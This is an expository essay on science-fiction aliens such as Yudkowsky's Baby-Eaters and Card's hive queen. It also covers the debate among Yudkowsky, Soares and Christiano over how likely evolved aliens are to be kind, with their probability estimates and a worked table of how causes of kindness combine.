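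## Invented aliens and estimates of how kind aliens would be

The longtermists who compared human and alien futures had no particular aliens in mind, but science-fiction writers have to be more specific. A writer might give a species a way of breeding and then work out what its members would believe. The result is a kind of model, and readers can check whether the morality follows from the biology. Such a story can't show that the species exists, but it supplies the detail that Kracher found missing from most philosophers' aliens.

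### The Baby-Eaters

In 2009 the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published "Three Worlds Collide", an eight-part story in which a human ship meets aliens near an exploded star. *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, by the novelist Peter Watts, quotes the story's purpose as "to illustrate some points on naturalistic metaethics", the study of what right and wrong could be in a purely natural world. Watts also admired the aliens' biology.

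*The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* introduces crystalline, insect-like creatures that eat nearly all their own children. The children have tiny bodies but full-sized brains. They can talk, and they protest while the adults eat them.

The ship's psychologist works out how this began. The aliens' ancestors had hundreds of young in a spawning season, as many fish do. When they were only about as clever as chimpanzees, they started to farm crystal to feed their young. Adults formed tribes to guard their fields and kept the tribe's young together in pens, but they couldn't grow enough crystal for all of them.

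Suppose ten parents each put 100 young into a pen that has food for ten. If the tribe kills 990 at random, each parent can expect one survivor. A parent who put in 200 could expect 1.8, so nobody gains by having fewer. But a parent who hides one child from the killing can also expect nearly two survivors, and if every parent hides several, the food runs out and few of the young grow up strong. The parents are mostly unrelated, so kinship can't stop them from cheating. In the story, the tribe deterred cheating by punishing merciful parents as traitors, and the aliens also came to punish anyone who failed to punish them.

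The aliens evolved emotions for enforcing this rule. As their societies became more complicated, those emotions also came to underlie honour, friendship and loyalty to the tribe. Their word for "good" therefore means "to eat children", and their symbol for "wrong" is the same as the one for "mercy". They later had the technology to change their bodies to bear one child at a time, but decided against it because they had come to see the killing as the central truth of life.

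The reuse of old emotions is the most believable part of the model. Churchland proposed something similar for humans, starting with care for infants. Eating the young also has real parallels, since burying beetles eat surplus larvae. The children's brains are harder to explain biologically, though the story's moral dilemma depends on victims who can talk. Brains use a lot of energy, so an animal that loses 99 of every 100 young should evolve to delay brain growth until after the killing.

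The Baby-Eaters love their children, and they see the killing as a noble sacrifice because they must overcome that love to do it. They therefore have some concern for individual welfare but overrule it, as Darwin's bees might. One of the humans asks whether somebody could convince the aliens that they were wrong. A colleague doubts that persuasion works like that, and Street would have a similar doubt, because the aliens' other values grew out of the practice.

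Their values do change in one respect. The aliens used to fight wars of extermination against anyone who disagreed with them. Then they discovered the scientific method, and with it the idea that a large group could be wrong because it had too little information. They killed everyone who rejected this idea and never had another war. So reasoning ended their wars but didn't make them merciful, and they still execute individual heretics.

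The invented aliens eat their young, and in some of their science fiction, wise elders from other planets explain that no species could evolve intelligence and cooperation without doing so. The satire applies to any argument that all thinking species must share the particular values of whoever is making it.

### Love in proportion to kinship

Yudkowsky also wrote a story called "Kindness to Kin". According to a reader quoted in the discussion of *How identical twin sisters feel about nieces vs their own daughters*, its aliens love their relatives in the proportions given by Hamilton's rule. They feel this love, whereas the organisms Hamilton imagined only behaved this way.

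An alien that cared about others in proportion to how closely they were related to it would care half as much about its sister as about itself, and an eighth as much about a cousin. It would care almost nothing for an adopted child or a friend of forty years, and in a house fire it would save a cousin it had never met rather than the friend.

Humans don't love their relatives in proportion to relatedness. An identical twin has a relatedness of 1/2 to her sister's daughter, the same as to her own, so by Hamilton's rule she should love them equally. The post about twins started with a report that twin sisters usually care more about their own children. Its author suggested that identical twins are too rare for selection to have adjusted human feelings to them. Readers offered a simpler explanation, that people become attached to babies they carry, hold and bring up, including adopted ones.

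One reader asked how an animal could know that a stranger was its cousin. Before genetic testing, the only evidence was usually somebody's word. If that were enough to win a person's devotion, swindlers would often pose as long-lost cousins. The aliens of "Kindness to Kin" would need a sense of kinship that is hard to fool. Amazon mollies can tell their own clone from others by smell, but telling a cousin from a half-sister would require a much finer sense.

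*Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests how such aliens might arise. If their ancestors were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups, selection might have given them instincts about exactly how much ancestry they shared with each individual, such as 50% or 12.5%. They would form alliances through shared genes or explicit agreements, and might never develop a general warmth that could extend to anyone.

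The supplement also argues that aliens with a hive's family structure might not need a general feeling of friendship towards allies, because ant workers are much more closely related to their queen than the members of an equally large human organization are to one another. This holds even if hive members are no more closely related than a human family, since the comparison is with a human group the size of the hive. A honeybee colony can have tens of thousands of members, all of them relatives, while most people in a town that size are unrelated. But if colonies traded with one another, as Wilson's termites do, they would have to get along with non-relatives.

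### Card's hive queen

In Orson Scott Card's novels *Ender's Game* (1985) and *Speaker for the Dead* (1986), only the queens of an insect-like species think, and their workers are more like limbs. The queens kill many humans before they realize that each has its own mind, and they regret the killings once they do. Humans then nearly exterminate the species, and the last queen comes to understand and trust the man who led the attack.

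One of Yudkowsky's readers considered the hive queen's empathy a serious flaw in *Speaker for the Dead*. The reader argued that sterile workers can pass on their genes only by helping the queen, so they would have no reason to evolve independent wishes. The queen would never have to consider anyone else's wishes, so she would not have evolved empathy. She would see other creatures as machines that might be useful or dangerous, and a war against humans would seem to her like weeding a field or eradicating smallpox.

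Another reader replied that the queen did have equals. Her species had many colonies, each with an intelligent queen, and she could understand a human as a colony with a single member.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that she could not have evolved to understand other minds, because a queen who misjudged her neighbours would lose territory or her life. But the reply doesn't explain her regret, since an animal can predict a rival's behaviour without minding if the rival dies. In some real ant species, unrelated queens found a nest and rear the first workers together, then fight until one is left. Thinking queens with that history might be excellent judges of character and feel very little for one another. Regret would be more likely if queens had needed the same allies for many years.

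### Sympathy as one solution among several

In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Yudkowsky explained why he expected some aliens to lack fellow feeling. He uses "empathy" to mean predicting another mind by using one's own as a model, and "sympathy" to mean being glad when someone else is glad and hurting when they hurt.

Yudkowsky thinks human ancestors needed empathy because a brain is too complicated to figure out from scratch. A hunter could not have built a theory of his neighbour's brain, but he had a similar brain and could ask what he would do in the neighbour's place. Yudkowsky connects this with mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when an animal does something and when it sees another do it. How much these cells contribute to human empathy is disputed, but his argument requires only that people use their own minds to understand others.

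Sympathy may have begun with relatives. A mother who feels some of her child's distress will help whether the child is hungry, cold or frightened, without needing a separate instinct for each. For selection to give her an abstract desire for her child to get what it wants, her brain would have needed some definition of "wanting". Her brain could already imagine the child's state, so feeling it as well was a small change.

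The same feeling was useful with allies. Vampire bats share blood with one another, and a human ancestor could have had a similarly narrow urge to feed its friends. But an ancestor who smiled when its friends smiled and winced when they winced would do them many kinds of favours and avoid making them angry.

A different sort of mind could predict others without any of this. Yudkowsky suggests it would see people as we might see a useful machine, such as a saw, with levers that have to be pulled in the right order. Some levers produce coins and others fire a bullet. Aliens who saw us this way might trade with us and keep treaties because they feared reprisals. Yudkowsky later added that they might have an instinct to keep promises. But they would not be our friends, and they would feel nothing for one another either.

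He wrote that since sympathy had evolved once, it could evolve again, perhaps in a significant fraction of intelligent species. The experiments on zebrafish and rodents give this some support, though they are better evidence that feelings can spread between animals than that the animals care about one another.

*Human Values Are Contingent* suggests that concern for everyone may also depend on accidents of cultural history. People who wince at a friend's injury have kept slaves, and the supplement credits Christian belief in the equality of souls before God with an important role in ending slavery. But the Mohists, a school of philosophers in ancient China, argued for impartial concern several centuries before Christianity, and early Buddhist texts recommend goodwill towards all living beings. Several cultures therefore reached similar ideas by different routes, though all of these ideas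 came from human brains.

### Soares's three conditions

In 2022, Soares described his view of aliens. He, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano all work on the risks of advanced AI, and their disagreement about alien kindness arose in a debate over whether AI would spare humanity.

Soares thinks human concern spread beyond kin for three reasons. Our ancestors' success depended on people outside their families. They weren't clever enough to calculate what each kind act would bring them, so general goodwill worked better than trying to. And they became intelligent so quickly that selection had too little time to remove the kindness that brought no return.

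People are fairly good at detecting partners who only pretend to care, and psychopaths have not taken over the human population. One could argue from this that real caring is useful and that kindness should therefore be common. Soares answers that other species could win trust by having minds that are easy to read, keeping a long record of honesty, or merging with their allies. Even a species that came to share its partners' aims could differ from us in how far it shared them, how patient it was and which kinds of cheating it noticed.

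He illustrates the result with a species of ant-people who would like to murder humans and lay eggs in their corpses. They trade with humans only because humans are strong enough to enforce a treaty. The humans are charmed and make cartoons in which little ant-people discover the meaning of friendship. The ant-people object that the humans are imagining feelings they never evolved, but the humans remain fond of them.

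Soares compares the ant-people to the aliens of *Ender's Game*, though the comparison is a little unfair because Card's hive queens regretted killing humans. He argues that kindness to aliens who don't return it is a human value, and that we can't assume the ant-people share it. He would have humans bargain for the safety of a weaker species rather than let the ant-people destroy it for the sake of getting along with them.

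He also put the odds that many advanced alien species are sentient, as opposed to few, at 1:2 or 1:3, a chance of a third or a quarter. To explain how a clever species might feel nothing, he imagined that what matters morally is saying "I sneezed" to oneself after a sneeze. Dogs and people sneeze for the same ancestral reasons, but those reasons don't explain the silent remark, so seeing a dog sneeze doesn't show that the dog said it too. In his view, an alien's intelligent behaviour could likewise occur without the inner process that makes humans conscious.

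His other estimates concern what aliens would do with the part of the universe they controlled:

- He thinks many more species would make something strange but worth celebrating than would fill space with worthless objects.
- Futures worse than an empty universe should be fairly rare, and he gives the worst physically possible future a chance below 0.5%.
- Most aliens would probably not be glad to meet us. Many would be grudging trading partners who would kill us if we were weaker, and a smaller number would be friendly.
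- An average alien future would still be much less valuable than a human one, by standards that welcome many kinds of minds.

For comparison, he also considered humans who stay at about their present intelligence and are never conquered. His odds put their chance of reaching one of his two best categories of future at about 82%. He calls all these numbers rough, unstable and off the cuff, and gives them only because he thinks they are more informative than words like "likely".

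### The 5% guess

An estimate attributed to Yudkowsky has become better known than Soares's odds. It comes from a live broadcast debate with the programmer George Hotz, which Glasp's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023) dates to 15 August 2023. According to a listener's partial transcript, Yudkowsky said that if he knew nothing else about aliens who turned up on Earth, he might give them about a five percent chance of being nice. Christiano used the same figure in summarizing Yudkowsky's view. Both reports are second-hand, and neither includes a calculation.

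The listener who transcribed the remark thought its estimate far too low, and gave visiting aliens at least a 50% chance of being as morally wise as the wisest humans. He argued that very intelligent beings would be curious about everything, including morality, and would learn whatever they had missed. This argument is close to Sidgwick's hope for the superior bee and has the same weakness, which is that a species could learn every fact about human kindness without wanting to imitate it.

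*Human Values Are Contingent* mentions an even lower figure, saying that Yudkowsky and Soares would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of the aliens we met cared about beings like us. This is a result they consider possible, not an estimate of how many aliens are kind.

### Christiano's reply

In a 2023 reply to Soares, Christiano defined kindness narrowly, as caring at least a little about what weaker creatures want, enough to make a trivial effort for them but not a large sacrifice. He observed that humans kill cows when they gain something by it, but that many also care a little about what the cows want. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on the wishes of whatever weak creatures existed.

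Christiano argues that selection can hardly remove a small preference for kindness, because acting on it uses almost no resources. He also expects evolved minds to have many different preferences, which makes it more likely that at least one of them is kind. He says he has no idea which conditions make evolved life kind, and he gives no percentage for aliens.

Christiano's main argument concerns the causes of human kindness. Yudkowsky had listed about ten, including humans' need to trade favours, their inability to keep exact track of favours and kinship, living near their allies, understanding others through empathy, and acquiring religions and a belief in moral truth. Yudkowsky took the length of the list as a sign that kindness depends on many accidents and would rarely arise again. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that nobody had chosen humans for having an unusual number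 of features that promote kindness, so if ten accidents made humans kinder, other species should have accidents of their own that made them kinder.

He also argued that the one observed case, humans, is some evidence of how kind aliens would be. Any evolved species that feared a more powerful mind would want to know whether that mind was kind, even if the species itself was not. Humans would be weaker evidence if they had picked out their oddest trait and asked whether aliens shared it, as someone might do with a love of art.

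Suppose someone is 90% sure that kindness occurs in 5% of intelligent species, and thinks that otherwise it occurs in 90% of them. She then learns that a randomly chosen species is kind. This is 18 times as likely if the higher figure is right, so her confidence in the lower one should fall from 90% to about 33%. Humans are not a random sample, though, and someone who chose her starting odds knowing that humans are kind shouldn't count that fact again.

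Christiano found one of Yudkowsky's points convincing: evolution shaped humans mostly while they were not very bright. If it had continued for long after they could calculate their own advantage, they might have become less kind. But Christiano thought this would happen only if kindness put people at a disadvantage.

Soares replied that caring about what weaker creatures want can mean many things. A powerful alien that wished to satisfy a baby's preferences might give the baby what it was reaching for, or might make it grow up first. If Soares were asked to spend five dollars on giving all the world's fish what they want, he would rather use the money to help them develop until they could understand friendship. He therefore doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. Aliens might care about us in some way and still do things we would hate.

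### One rare cause or ten small ones

Soares and Christiano partly disagree about how the causes of kindness combine. Suppose kindness has a single cause, which gives ten points of kindness to the half of all intelligent species that have it. The average is five points, but half of species have none. Now suppose there are ten causes, each worth one point and each present in half of all species independently of the others. The average is still five, but only about one species in a thousand has none. When many causes add up, species resemble one another more, and humans are less likely to be an extreme case.

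But a species might need all ten causes before it becomes kind at all, in which case a longer list would make kindness rarer. The next table shows what share of species would be kind under different rules for combining the causes, again assuming that the causes are independent.

| Rule | Each cause occurs in 5% of species | Each cause occurs in 50% of species |
|---|---|---|
| One cause, which is enough by itself | 5% | 50% |
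| Ten causes, any one of which is enough | 40% | 99.9% |
| Ten causes, at least three needed | 1.2% | 94.5% |
| Ten causes, all needed | about 1 in 10 trillion | 0.1% |

Soares seems to treat his three conditions as jointly necessary, since he asks how often all three occur together. If each occurred independently in half of all species, one species in eight would have all three. If any one of them were enough to make a species somewhat kind, seven in eight would be.

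Neither man has shown which rule is right. Human kindness seems to have several partly separate sources, because parental feeling, friendship and religious teaching can each make a person kind without the others. That favours Christiano. But some of the sources depend on one another. An animal that lives alone has no allies to sympathize with and nobody to trade favours with, so losing sociality could remove half the sources at once.

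### Applying both arguments to a hive and a clonal species

Neither Soares nor Christiano worked through a real hive or clonal species, so applying their arguments to one is partly guesswork. It also requires separating how a species treats outsiders from how it treats its own members, which their estimates tend to mix. Most of the estimates concern kindness towards outsiders, and a species might treat its own members far better or worse than it treats us. The Baby-Eaters, for example, greet the human ship as friends but eat their own children.

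A hive fails Soares's condition about sociality within the colony, because a worker's success depends almost entirely on her relatives. It comes closer to meeting the condition about calculation, because ants recognize one another by smell and can end up caring for a stranger. The condition about time is harder to apply. Selection has had plenty of time to remove wasteful generosity from hives, but the condition concerns how long a species kept evolving after it became intelligent. On balance, Soares's argument suggests that a hive would be loyal to its own members and indifferent to outsiders, unless colonies had long depended on one another.

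Christiano would presumably ask what a hive has that humans lack. Its workers rear young that are not their own, some rescue the wounded, and workers that never breed have no children competing for their attention. Any of these traits might leave a thinking descendant with some fondness for the weak. Matabele ants attack wounded outsiders, which is evidence against that fondness extending to strangers. But in supercolonies of the garden ant, workers from many nests mix freely, which suggests that who counts as a stranger can change.

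Yudkowsky's account of empathy raises a further problem for hives with rigid castes, because using one's own mind as a model works only if the other mind is similar. A worker who imagined herself in a soldier's place might badly misjudge the soldier, and she would find a queen even harder to understand. Fellow feeling might therefore develop within castes but be weak between them.

The shortcut should work better in a clonal species than in humans, because clones' minds would be as alike at birth as two minds can be. Sympathy within the clone might therefore be unusually strong. But a clone is the extreme case of a species that needs nobody outside its family, and if its members could recognize one another as reliably as Amazon mollies do, they would rarely extend that sympathy to strangers by mistake. Soares's argument therefore predicts a sharper boundary between family and strangers in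 clones than in hives.

Clones are more likely to meet his condition about time, because clonal lineages adapt slowly. If a thinking clone somehow acquired a general kindness that brought it no advantage, selection might take a long time to remove it. By Christiano's argument, even a very clannish clone could have a small preference for leaving weaker creatures alone, as long as doing so required almost no sacrifice.

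### What such estimates are worth

Nobody has ever checked a forecast about alien kindness. Unlike forecasters of elections or rainfall, people who make these estimates can't learn from their mistakes, and there is no record to show whether Yudkowsky's 5% deserves more trust than his listener's 50%. Agreement between people who discuss the subject together adds little evidence. For example, another participant in the debate with Christiano thought 5% sounded about right, but he had already heard that it was Yudkowsky's guess.

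Some of the disagreement may also be about what "kind" and "nice" mean. If a civilization as rich as ours spent a millionth of its yearly output on weaker creatures, it would spend roughly $100 million a year, enough to run a few large nature reserves. Christiano would call such a civilization kind, but Yudkowsky might not call it nice, especially if it had turned the rest of the planet into farmland.

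Soares gives his odds that many advanced species are sentient on the assumption that there is no huge mistake in his understanding of minds. He puts the chance of such a mistake at about one in four and doesn't know what he would believe in that case. Allowing for every possibility, his overall probability could be anywhere from about 19% to 50%.

The reasons behind the numbers are more useful, because biologists can test some of them on living animals. If Soares is right about sociality, animals that depend on unrelated partners should be more generous to them. The contrast between generous grey parrots, which live in large flocks, and ungenerous macaws fits this prediction, but these are only two species and may differ in other ways that matter more.
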